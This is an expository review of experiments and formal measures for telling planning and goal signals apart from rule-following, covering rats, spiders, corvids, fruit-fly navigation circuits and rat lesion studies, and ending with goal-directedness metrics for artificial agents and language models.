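Latent learning resembles the first test, because the rat already knows the maze and only the reward changes. Menezes and colleagues gave a successor learner 50 unrewarded trials in a simulated maze like Tolman's. Once they added a reward, it learned faster than a learner with no earlier experience. Like Karn and Munn's rats, it also learned faster if its unrewarded trials had ended at the future reward site. A learner based on Dyna showed no such difference. The successor learner's predictions depend on how it moved while exploring, so ending trials at one place makes it predict more visits there.

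That match favours the successor representation only weakly. The simulated learner mastered the task only when Menezes and colleagues made it repeatedly replay a step from the goal to itself, and the real rats could have found being lifted out of the maze slightly rewarding. Either way, latent learning is good evidence against Thorndike's theory but only weak evidence for planning.

### The shortcut that most rats don't take

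Tolman's best-known evidence for a map in the rat's head came from the sunburst maze experiment, which he published with Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish in 1946. Their rats learned to reach food by crossing a round table and following a path with several right-angled turns. The experimenters then blocked that path and added 18 straight ones radiating from the table. One of these, path 6, led almost directly to where the food had been.

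Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 ran to the end of path 6. If they had chosen evenly among the 12 paths that counted, only about four would have done so. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, point out several problems with this result. The only light in the room was a lamp behind the food, so a rat could have reached path 6 by the rule "go towards the lamp". When a rat chose one of the six leftmost paths, which were shorter and led away from the food, the experimenters counted its second choice instead. Every rat also tried the blocked path first, and the rats explored for an average of three and a half minutes before committing to a path.

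Duvelle and Grieves collected 13 studies, including the original, with 47 experiments in total. Animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred a path next to the blocked one, and in 26% they had no clear preference. Two studies copied the original apparatus and training schedule closely, and neither found shortcutting. Several of the apparent successes are doubtful. One involved four blind rats, and people who took the shortcut in virtual mazes were following the light.

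The preference for neighbouring paths looks more like rule-following. Carolyn Harley reported that 126 rats in a circular version chose a neighbouring path 90% of the time. David Olton had argued that a sensible rat would try to rejoin its old route beyond the barrier. But usually only one of the two neighbouring paths crosses that route, and Duvelle and Grieves found no preference for that path across the experiments. The rats may have been leaving the table in roughly the direction that used to work.

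These failures don't show that rats cannot plan. The planner in the corridor example stores which places connect, but it has never been on path 6, so it has no record of where that path goes. To choose path 6, a rat must also work out the direction of the food from the turns of the old path. A detour along familiar paths is a fairer test of planning, because the rat has already learned every step.

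### Spiders that choose a path before losing sight of the prey

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that eat other spiders. A *Portia* often reaches its prey by a roundabout route, losing sight of it on the way. *Extended spider cognition* credits Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson with demonstrating this route planning in experiments, and cites Fiona Cross and Jackson on the working memory this planning requires.

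*Scene analysis in the natural environment* describes an experiment in which the spider starts on a pedestal and can see prey in one of two trays. Each tray is at the end of a bent metal rod that rises from the ground. The spider turns its main eyes to one object after another, climbs down, and walks to the rod that leads to the prey. It can no longer see the prey from the ground, but it does this even when the rod is on the far side of the arena.

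*Arthropod Intelligence?* describes a later version with lures made from prey spiders at the end of one path and dead leaves of similar size at the end of the other. Shallow water surrounded the platform, and *Portia* avoids getting wet, so the spider first had to walk directly away from the lures. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports a similar test of 15 species of spider-eating jumping spider, with a dead spider in a box at the end of one path and an empty box at the end of the other. All 15 species chose the correct path significantly more often than the wrong one, although they could neither see nor smell the prey from the base of the tower.

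A rule table cannot explain these choices, because the spider can't see from the ground which path leads to prey. Rules with internal state can explain them. The spider might look at the prey, trace the path back with its eyes to where it meets the ground, remember that spot and walk to it. It would store one location and would not need to predict the result of taking either path. Evolution could have favoured such a routine in species that hunt this way.

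An experimenter could distinguish between the accounts by setting up three paths, two of which lead to prey, and removing a section of the path the spider is heading for while it climbs down. If the spider had worked out both routes to prey, it could go straight to the other one, but if it had stored only one spot, it would have to climb back up and look again.

### The two-step task

Detour tests usually give one informative choice per animal, but a task that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011 gives hundreds per participant. A participant first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state *a* on 70% of trials and to state *b* on 30%, and option B does the reverse. In each state the participant chooses again and may win a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

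The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose the participant chooses A, lands unexpectedly in *b* and wins. A model-free learner raises the value of A and tends to repeat it. A planner raises the value of *b*, and B is the better way to get there. If both states had a value of 0.5 and the win raises *b* to 0.75, the planner computes:

*Q*(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

*Q*(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

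After a win that follows a rare transition, the planner tends to switch to B. After a win that follows a common transition, both learners are more likely to repeat their choice. Researchers therefore look for an interaction in which reward makes repetition more likely after common transitions and less likely after rare ones.

Planning brings little benefit in the original task. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, found that a simulated planner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and a model-free learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports no advantage from planning in this task. People will still plan if someone explains the task, but animals tend to give up on strategies that bring no extra reward.

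Akam and colleagues therefore simulated a simpler version of the kind that suits animals. Common transitions happened 80% of the time, and there was no second choice. One state paid off with a probability of 0.8 and the other with 0.2, and the two swapped every 50 trials. The planner now won 64.9% of the time and the model-free learner 59.4%. (A player who always knew the better state would win 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.)

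But the change that made planning worthwhile also made it easier to imitate, and even the ordinary model-free learner now showed the interaction. When the learner strongly favoured one option, that option was usually correct, and correct choices lead to more rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones. The learner then repeated the choice because it already favoured it. Akam and colleagues removed this false signal by adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices.

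That correction doesn't help detect two other strategies that imitate planning. One, which Akam and colleagues call "reward-as-cue", ends up with four rules. It chooses A after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, and B after a reward in *b* or no reward in *a*. It uses only information from the last trial, and it wins more often than the model-free learners. Researchers can distinguish it from a planner because a planner's choices also reflect earlier trials.

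The other imitator keeps a running estimate of which state is better. It chooses A if *a* is probably better, and B otherwise. It never calculates what its choice will lead to, yet it won about as often as the planner and showed almost the same pattern over many trials. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by checking which model fitted the choices better, but they used ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, whereas people in these experiments typically do about 200.

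Both imitators are sets of condition-action rules with internal state that an animal could learn from reward alone. It would need long training to learn that the place where it was last rewarded predicts the best next choice, so animals that have trained for weeks are more likely to use these rules than people who have had the task explained and do 200 trials. *Lasting dynamic effects of the psychedelic 2,5-dimethoxy-4-iodoamphetamine ((±)-DOI) on cognitive flexibility* describes a version of the task for 82 mice in which the transitions stayed fixed while the better of two ports reversed repeatedly. In that design, behaviour that looks like planning may come from the four rules.

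Akam and colleagues also suggest reversing the transitions from time to time, so that A starts to lead mostly to *b*. After a reward in *a*, the better choice is then A under one arrangement and B under the other, so the four rules fail. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* used a version with such reversals, each announced by a cue. Reversals make imitation harder but not impossible. A system that tracked both which state is rewarded and where each option usually leads would need only one rule for each of the four combinations, and it could learn those rules given enough reversals.

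The corridor swap is a stronger test of planning because it happens only once. The animal has had no chance to learn a rule from earlier swaps, and the experimenter counts only its first choice at the junction. However, each animal supplies only one data point, so the experimenter needs many animals or many different mazes.

### Ravens that save a tool for later

In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that orangutans and bonobos would carry a tool to another room and bring it back an hour or 14 hours later to get food. Kabadayi and Osvath ran similar experiments on five hand-raised ravens (*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, 2017). Ravens don't habitually use tools or trade in the wild, so an instinct for hiding food could not easily explain success in these experiments.

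The ravens learned that one kind of stone released food from a box, and that a person would exchange one kind of token for food. Later, with the box or the person gone, they chose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. Fifteen minutes later, they had a chance to use what they had taken.

| Test | Stone | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Chose and used the object after 15 minutes | 79% of trials | 78% of the tokens they took |
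| Chose and used the object after 17 hours | 89% | 96% |
| Chose the object over an immediate treat, 15-minute wait | 74% | 73% |
| Chose the object over an immediate treat, no long wait | 100% | 100% |

Kabadayi and Osvath also stress that the ravens took the useful object in all eight of their first trials, before they could have learned anything from the delay. They add that the birds gave up the treat more often when they could use the object sooner, which suggests that the birds were weighing a future event and not just attracted to the object.

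Critics thought that attraction to the stone and the token was enough to explain the choices, because both had brought food during training and the other objects never had. In *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, Hampton (2019) concluded that the report did not demonstrate planning and called for experiments that explicitly test the alternative explanations.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, turned this objection into a working model. The simulated animal stores a value *v* for each response to each stimulus and a value *w* for each stimulus. When response *B* to stimulus *S* leads to a new stimulus *S*′, both values move towards what *S*′ is worth:

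change in *v*(*S*, *B*) = *α*[*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *v*(*S*, *B*)]

change in *w*(*S*) = *α*[*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *w*(*S*)]

Here *u* is the inborn value of a stimulus, such as food, and *α* sets the speed of learning. Food first gives value to the sight of the box. The sight of the box can then reward taking the stone, although taking the stone does not itself produce food.

Lind set *α* to 0.2, the food's value to 6 and each response's starting value to 1. If the box has no value at first and the small penalty for each response is ignored, the value of taking the stone rises to about 3.1 after eight practice runs, and the value of taking the token rises to almost 6 after 35. Five unrewarded experiences reduce the value of taking a useless object to 0.33. Lind's simulated animal chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e*ᵛ. With four objects on the tray, it has about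 an 85% chance of taking the stone and a 99% chance of taking the token on the first test of each task. Four such animals in each task would have roughly an even chance of getting all eight first trials right, so the ravens' success on those trials is weak evidence for planning.

The model also reproduced the effect of the delay. When the ravens could use the object at once, every correct choice quickly brought food. With a delay, they handled the object twice for each reward. The test without a long wait also came last, so the birds had more practice by then.

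Lind's simulation of 500 animals matched the main patterns in the raven and ape studies, though not every number. It underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone. It also predicted too many successes in Mulcahy and Call's final test, in which the apes received food for bringing back the tool without using it. Two new apes brought it back in only 2 of 16 trials. When Lind removed the stimulus values and left only links from stimulus to response, the model failed completely, and the simulated animals increasingly took the immediate treat. So the results rule out Thorndike's simple link, but not a model-free learner in which objects and places can acquire value.

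Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) maintained their position in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*. They defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in areas where it has no inborn tendency to do so. Lind points out that the simulated animal meets this definition, although it cannot imagine any future. The definition describes what an animal achieves but not how it does so. On the evidence so far, Lind's argument is stronger, because the ravens may have planned but could have succeeded in the experiments without planning.

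### Choosing between tools that have both paid off

A better test offers several objects that have all brought food, only one of which will be useful next. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, cite a study in which children under five failed such a test. The children remembered which problem they had seen but chose at random between two valuable objects.

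Boeckle and colleagues taught crows to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a dispenser. The crows then practised a fixed sequence in which they saw the tube with food inside, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the tube ten minutes after that. Four of the nine crows that entered training completed it. In the test they saw either the platform or the dispenser, so the stick, which had brought the most food in the practice sequence, was useless. A crow that guessed would be right one time in five. One crow chose the right tool in nine of ten trials, two chose it in seven, and the fourth chose it in three.

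A single stored value for each tool therefore cannot explain what three of the crows did. But they could have followed the rule "if you last saw the platform, take the stone", since training had already paired each tool with its apparatus. A crow following this rule needs to remember the apparatus for five minutes but need not expect to see it again. Boeckle and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot completely exclude associative learning, and propose a control in which the crow watches someone remove or destroy the apparatus before it chooses. A crow that plans should then take the piece of apple on offer, while one that follows the rule should still take the stone. De Mahy and colleagues criticised the result, and Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2021) replied in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour*.

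Problems with several hidden stages put more demands on memory. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave crows tasks that required using one tool to get another, with each stage out of sight of the others. A crow could not rely on seeing the next step, but it might still have learned the value of each tool in the chain.

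Tests with tools involve a future task, but the animal wants the food both now and later. An experimenter can separate present and future wants by letting a bird eat its fill of one food, so that it prefers another now but will want the first again later. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, cites work of this kind by Lucy Cheke and Nicola Clayton suggesting that Eurasian jays can store food for a future need that conflicts with their present appetite. A bird following a rule based only on current hunger would store the wrong food. However, a jay that has already stored and retrieved food in the test may have learned which food was worth storing, so its first choice is again the best evidence.

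The same review describes scrub jays that stored food in places where they expected to get no breakfast. The rule "store food where you have gone hungry" would produce that behaviour without any thought of the next morning. Other researchers tried the experiment with Canada jays and did not find the effect.

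## Looking for a goal signal in the nervous system

Several of the planning tests left two models that predict the same choices. An experimenter can sometimes tell them apart by looking for activity in the nervous system that represents the animal's goal.

### What would count

Suppose a fly keeps walking north. A goal signal would be activity in its brain that represents north as the direction to travel, rather than the direction the fly is facing. If a gust turns the fly east, this activity should stay the same. Some part of the brain should compare it with the fly's current heading, and the result should determine which way the fly turns. If an experimenter changes the activity to represent south, the fly should turn around and keep walking south.

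A correlation between a cell's activity and the goal doesn't establish that the cell signals the goal. When a fly whose goal is to walk north is heading north, a compass cell, which tracks heading, would correlate with the goal just as well. The activity could also be a by-product of the commands sent to the legs. The experimenter has to change the heading while the goal stays the same to test the first possibility, and then change the signal itself to test the second.

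Stimulating cells can also mislead, because stimulating any cell that drives left turns will make the fly turn left, whatever the fly's goal is. Stimulating a goal signal should make the fly turn left from some starting headings and right from others, and the fly should stop turning when it faces the new goal direction.

### The fly's heading and its goal

Hungry, overheated fruit flies often pick an arbitrary direction relative to a distant landmark and walk that way for hundreds of body lengths. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, studied this behaviour in flies that walked on a floating ball with their heads held still. As the fly turned, a blue bar on a surrounding screen moved the way the sun would appear to move.

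Two groups of cells in the centre of the fly's brain each have a single patch of activity. In the EPG cells, or compass cells, the patch moves round a ring as the fly turns. In the FC2 cells, it moves from side to side across a structure called the fan-shaped body. Over whole recordings, the bar's position correlated at 0.88 with the EPG patch and at 0.61 with the FC2 patch. From these correlations alone, the FC2 cells would look like a second, less accurate compass.

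The researchers then made the bar jump by 90° and held it there for two seconds, which to the fly is like a sudden turn. The EPG patch moved by about 90°, while the FC2 patch on average stayed where it was. The FC2 result comes from 17 jumps in seven flies, and includes only jumps after which the fly clearly went back to its old heading. This selection is reasonable because a fly that didn't go back might have changed its goal, but the result doesn't show what the FC2 cells do after the other jumps.

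In the next experiment, a laser activated light-sensitive FC2 cells at one of two places, about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. The full width covers 360°, so the two places should stand for goals about 180° apart. On average, 16 flies adopted headings for the two places that differed by 166°. In ten control flies without the light-sensitive protein, the laser had no measurable effect on FC2 activity, and the headings for the two places overlapped more.

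Stimulating the same place sent each fly in a consistent direction, but that direction differed between flies. This fits a goal expressed in the compass's own coordinates, because the compass patch lines up with the outside world differently in each fly. Flies also took longer to reach the new heading when they started further from it.

### How the comparison produces a turn

Both groups of cells connect to 24 cells called PFL3, half of which steer the fly left and half right. They form 12 pairs. The two cells of a pair receive the same goal input, but each responds best to a different heading. Mussells Pires and colleagues modelled the firing rate of one cell as:

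rate = *f*(cos(*H* − *H*ₚ) + *d* cos(*G* − *G*ₚ))

Here *H* is the fly's heading, *G* its goal, *H*ₚ and *G*ₚ the heading and goal that excite this cell most, and *d* the relative strength of the goal input. The function *f* is a curve that gets steeper as the input grows. This makes the total on each side depend on how heading and goal line up, because a cell that receives strong heading and goal inputs together fires much more than two cells that receive one each. If *f* were a straight line, the peaks and troughs of the cosines would cancel across the 12 cells on each side, and both totals would be the same whatever the heading.

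A second team, Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, used a similar model in which the two sides receive copies of the heading shifted by 67.5° in opposite directions. If the goal lies at an angle *e* to the right of the fly's heading, the totals vary roughly as follows:

right = cos(*e* − 67.5°)

left = cos(*e* + 67.5°)

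right − left = 1.85 sin *e*

The table gives the totals relative to their average level, in arbitrary units.

| Where the goal lies | Right | Left | Difference | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | None |
| 30° to the right | 0.79 | −0.13 | 0.92 | Right |
| 90° to the right | 0.92 | −0.92 | 1.85 | Right, faster |
| 90° to the left | −0.92 | 0.92 | −1.85 | Left, faster |
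| Directly behind | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 | None |

The last row shows a flaw, since a fly facing directly away from its goal would get no signal to turn. Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies turn fast in that position. They traced this to a related group of cells, PFL2, which are most active when the fly faces away from its goal. Activating these cells made flies slow down and turn in an unpredictable direction. PFL2 cells therefore seem to strengthen turning without setting its direction.

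Stimulating PFL3 cells on one side made flies turn towards that side. Strongly activating a similar cell type, PFL1, did not. So PFL3 activity makes the fly turn, and FC2 activity sets the heading at which it stops turning. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021) had already suggested from the wiring that PFL3 cells turn the fly towards a goal, so these experiments tested an existing prediction.

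The same fly can also steer by a simpler rule. Mussells Pires and colleagues blew air at flies from a fixed direction in the virtual world, and the flies turned to face it. After the air stopped and the bar jumped by 180°, the flies usually turned back to the direction the wind had come from. Flies with silenced compass cells still faced the wind while it blew, which requires only the rule "if the wind is on the left, turn left", but they could not find its direction afterwards. Silencing about ten of the 24 PFL3 cells reduced the number of remembered directions by roughly one out of six, as the model predicted.

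Goal-based steering and direct responses to stimuli can act through the same downstream neurons. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) reports that DNa02, a neuron that carries steering commands out of the brain, combines goal-based signals with signals driven directly by smell and temperature. A recording from DNa02 alone therefore could not show whether a particular turn depended on a goal.

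### Goals that last, change and disappear

In *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025) kept flies on floating balls for a week or more. Many walked in much the same direction day after day, and one ended up 264 metres from its virtual starting point. When the bar jumped by 90° every hour, most flies corrected for most of the jumps. The rule "keep the bar where it is now" cannot explain this, because a fly following it would accept each new position.

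In another experiment, 29 flies spent some nights without the bar, during which they walked in circles. Their directions before and after those nights differed by 28.6° on average, compared with 23.9° when the bar stayed on. Unrelated directions would differ by about 90°. A fly can therefore retain a direction through 12 hours in which it cannot pursue it.

Nobody has yet found where the fly stores its longer-term goal. Mussells Pires and colleagues saw the patch of FC2 activity wander while that goal seemed unchanged, and concluded that the goal is not necessarily stored in FC2 activity. The alignment between the compass patch and the bar sometimes shifts within half an hour, so a direction stored in compass coordinates should drift unless something corrects it. Weisman and colleagues suggest that a chance asymmetry in brain development may give each fly a lifelong preferred direction.

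A goal can also change within minutes. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) let flies walk in the dark through a virtual corridor that smelled of cider vinegar. The flies followed its edge, repeatedly leaving the corridor and returning. Outside it, they had only the wind to orient by, which doesn't indicate where the edge is. In six flies, the FC2 patch began to point towards the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. Silencing FC2 cells made the flies worse at returning.

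Inside the vinegar corridor, however, FC2 activity followed the fly's current heading. The cells therefore meet the criteria for a goal signal in some situations but not others, and an experimenter who recorded them only inside the corridor would have found no sign of a goal.

FC2 cells may not choose the goal either. In *How the fly holds a single goal*, Nanni and Lee (2026) examined a wiring diagram of a fly's brain and found that four cells probably inhibit all 85 FC2 cells about equally. The FC2 cells lack the local excitation that would let one goal suppress another and then sustain itself. When Nanni and Lee gave a simulated circuit a stronger and a weaker goal, it kept both, in a ratio of about 60 to 40. They conclude that FC2 cells refine a goal chosen elsewhere. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on wiring and simulation, and they could not rule out that another route selects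 a goal if its connections are very strong.

### A direction or a wanted outcome

The fly experiments are strong evidence for a stored reference value. The bar jumps are independent disturbances, and the fly's own turns cancel them. In the wind task, silencing the compass ended the control. The tests on rats guarding food did not include a comparable silencing step. In the fly, the experimenters also found a signal for the reference value and reset it.

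The FC2 experiments are weak evidence that the fly represents an outcome it wants. When a laser activated its FC2 cells, the fly walked in a new direction even though there was nothing there for it, much as a thermostat follows a new setting when someone turns its dial.

Rewards and punishments can set the direction a fly takes. Dan, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *A neural circuit architecture for rapid learning in goal-directed navigation*, used heat to teach flies which headings to prefer. Siliciano and colleagues delivered vinegar whenever a fly walked in a certain range of directions, and after a single session the fly was better at tracking a corridor that required walking in those directions. But reward could simply strengthen the fly's tendency to walk in a direction, as it strengthens a response in Thorndike's theory.

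Outcome devaluation could distinguish these possibilities. An experimenter could teach a fly to find one attractive odour to the left of the wind and another to the right, then make one of them unattractive while the fly is off the ball. When tested in clean air, a fly that stored only directions would still go both ways, while a fly that linked each direction to its odour should avoid the direction of the odour that was made unattractive. If the FC2 patch also stopped pointing that way before the fly met the odour again, the goal signal would depend on the current value of an outcome.

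### Two kinds of control in the rat

Experiments on rats have combined devaluation with brain damage. In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau compared two neighbouring areas at the front of the brain, the prelimbic and the infralimbic cortex. Before training, they used a toxin to destroy the prelimbic cortex in one group of rats and the infralimbic cortex in another, and gave a third group sham surgery.

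Every rat then learned to press one lever for food pellets and another lever, in a different box, for sucrose solution. It earned about 500 rewards on one lever and 50 on the other. Before each test, the rat had free access to one of the two foods for an hour. It then had 15 minutes at each lever, during which pressing earned no rewards.

| Group | Rats | Lever with 50 rewards | Lever with about 500 rewards |
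|---|---|---|---|
| Sham surgery | 10 | Pressed less for the devalued food | No difference |
| Infralimbic damage | 7 | Pressed less for the devalued food | Pressed less for the devalued food |
| Prelimbic damage | 10 | No difference | No difference |

All three groups had learned to press at the same rate. All three also visited the food tray less often after eating their fill of the food it supplied. So the rats with prelimbic damage had registered the change in the food's value, but the change did not affect their pressing.

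The groups were small, and the statistical test for the whole pattern only just reached significance (*F* = 3.5, *p* ≈ 0.046). The pattern would be less convincing if it were the only evidence.

Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Balleine found a similar division in the striatum, deeper in the brain. In 2004 they trained rats to press for sucrose on a schedule that tends to produce habits, then paired the sucrose with illness to make it unattractive. Intact rats and rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, the part nearer the midline, kept pressing when tested without sucrose. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, further out, pressed less. In 2005, with Sean Ostlund, they trained rats on two levers with different outcomes, which normally keeps pressing sensitive to the outcomes' value. Damaging the rear of the dorsomedial striatum, or temporarily inactivating it with a drug, abolished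 the effects of both devaluation and contingency degradation.

Other areas are also involved. *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* (2013) reports that mice with damage to premotor cortex were insensitive to devaluation even in a context where intact mice were sensitive to it. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) discusses six people with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex who had trouble adjusting their behaviour when a goal changed.

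These findings do not mean that the prelimbic cortex stores the rat's goal. The thesis *Coordination des actions et des habitudes* reports, based on temporary inactivation, that the area has a crucial but transient role in acquiring goal-directed responses. In *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012) found that rats did not need the wider medial prefrontal cortex to adjust to a changed contingency. The infralimbic cortex is also not necessary for all automatic behaviour, since rats with damage to either the prelimbic or the infralimbic cortex learned a sequence of actions normally, according to *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* (2022). As *Prelimbic and Infralimbic Neurons Signal Distinct Aspects of Appetitive Instrumental Behavior* (2013) points out, damage can show that an area is necessary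 for some ability, but not what its cells signal.

### Why one set of rules has trouble with this

Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Damage to one area removes one ability and spares another, while damage to a second area does the opposite. One-way results are easier to explain in other ways. If only prelimbic damage had an effect, the reason might be that adjusting to a food's value is difficult and any brain damage impairs difficult tasks.

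Infralimbic damage made well-practised pressing more sensitive to the food's value, which is hard to explain if the rat's brain contained only links from situations to responses that grow stronger with practice. Damage that weakened these links might make the rat press both levers less, but it would not reduce pressing specifically on the lever for the food the rat had just eaten. To press that lever less, the rat must still have had information about which lever produced which food, even after 500 rewards.

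The defender of a single system can reply that damage may have changed a setting within it. Suppose the rate of pressing is:

rate = *h* + *wv*

Here *h* is the strength of the habit, *v* is the current value of the lever's food, and *w* is the weight the rat gives to that value. Practice normally reduces *w* to zero. If infralimbic damage prevents this reduction and prelimbic damage keeps *w* at zero from the start, the formula reproduces all six results in the table. Killcross and Coutureau's interpretation was similar. They thought the infralimbic cortex probably allows habits to override goal-directed actions, rather than storing the habits itself.

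The reply shows that a double dissociation does not prove there are two separate systems. It does not show that Thorndike's kind of rule is enough, because *v* is the current value of the particular food that this lever produces. The defender could instead propose two sets of rules in different places, but one set would still have to include *v* in its conditions.

### Is a goal only one more condition?

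A critic might accept all these findings and say that a goal signal is just another condition in a rule, such as "if the stored direction is north and the heading is east, turn left". Westeinde and colleagues make a related point about single PFL3 cells, for which the goal input is "simply a fixed bias" that makes each cell respond more or less strongly to heading.

The dispute is verbal if both sides accept the same internal parts and make the same predictions. Suppose one researcher says the fly follows the rule "turn towards *g*", where *g* is a stored direction, and another says *g* is the fly's goal. If both expect *g* to stay the same when the bar jumps and the fly to turn in a new direction when a laser changes *g*, they disagree only about the word "goal".

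The researchers disagree about facts if the first denies that *g* exists and proposes separate links from each position of the bar to a turn. Sending the fly in a new direction would then require changing many links, so moving one patch of activity should not be enough. The FC2 experiment counts against that model. The researchers would also disagree about facts if one thought that *g* depended on the current value of something the fly expected to find, because devaluing that thing should then change *g*.

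Kaelbling and Rosenschein's function from information to action has no term for the agent's current goal, so it does not specify what the agent will do when someone changes that goal directly. Using a laser to alter neural activity, an experimenter can therefore distinguish a mechanism that has a goal signal from one that does not, even if both always produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

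## Testing artificial agents by behaviour and by internal signals

An experimenter can reset an artificial agent, unlike a rat or a fly, to its exact state before a test and repeat the test as often as needed. In the corridor-swap test of planning, each rat supplies only one informative choice, but a program reset after every trial can supply a thousand. The experimenter can also read and change every number inside the program, whereas the fly researchers could reach only a few types of cell.

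A trained neural network is hard to understand even with full access to its internals, because it contains millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers have therefore developed formal measures that use only behaviour, and ways to look for goals and plans inside the network.

### Weighing a goal against a table of rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to calculate how likely it is that a system is an "agent" rather than a "device". Their devices map inputs to outputs, while their agents act to achieve a goal. If both are equally likely at the start, Bayes's rule gives:

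*P*(agent | actions) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*ᵈ)

Here *M*ₐ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agent hypotheses, and *M*ᵈ is the same average over the device hypotheses.

The test used a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device was a table that set the next move based on the kind of square ahead and the triangle's last move. With six kinds of square and four possible moves, the table has 24 entries, so there are 4²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, possible tables. Each agent had one balloon as its goal and usually took a shortest route to it. Both devices and agents could make random errors.

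The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so the lower score wins.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
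| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the difference corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent.

The classifications depend heavily on which hypotheses are included. The triangle that changed balloons is classified as an agent only if agents may switch goals. Without that option, its agent score rises to 92.1 and it is classified as a device. The random triangle is classified as a device with 92% probability, although neither description fits it well.

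Classifying a system as an "agent" also gives little evidence about its mechanism. Orseau and colleagues accept that a purely reactive system, such as a network that plays Go well without searching ahead, can be easier to describe by its goal. Their result for the balloons is therefore evidence against small tables, but not against larger sets of rules. If the devices included every possible program, some of them would be planners, and the contrast between devices and agents would largely disappear.

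### How well a goal predicts actions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. They describe the goal by a utility function *U* and assume that the system chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to:

*e*^(*β* × expected *U* after *a*)

The number *β* represents how reliably the system chooses what serves the goal. For a single decision with *k* possible actions, the score is:

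score = maximum over *β* of the average of [ln *p*(*a*) − ln(1/*k*)]

Here *p*(*a*) is the predicted probability of the action the system took, and 1/*k* is the probability an observer would assign to it by guessing. The score for a series of decisions is the sum of the scores for each decision.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction has *β* = ln 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 for moving towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

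A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the cheese's position. A mouse that cannot affect whether it gets cheese scores zero. The score falls when a goal becomes easier to reach, because success is then weaker evidence that the system was trying to reach it.

If utility can depend on the actions themselves, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, for the same reason that any behaviour maximises some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making utility depend on results, such as where the mouse ends up. Even then, a mouse that follows the rule "go towards the smell of cheese" gets the maximum score. The score measures how well a goal summarises behaviour in the situations tested, so two systems with the same score may behave differently elsewhere.

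The measure also does not reliably distinguish a goal from a step towards it. Suppose a rat's lever turns on a lamp, and the lamp alone determines whether food arrives. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the score for the lamp is at least as high as the score for the food. To find out whether the rat is working for the lamp or the food, an experimenter would have to break the connection between them or devalue the food.

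### Not trying and not being able

A system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these with the formula:

goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*ᶜ − *R*₀)

*R* is the system's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*ᶜ is the result it would get if it used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means the system used its abilities fully, even if the result is poor.

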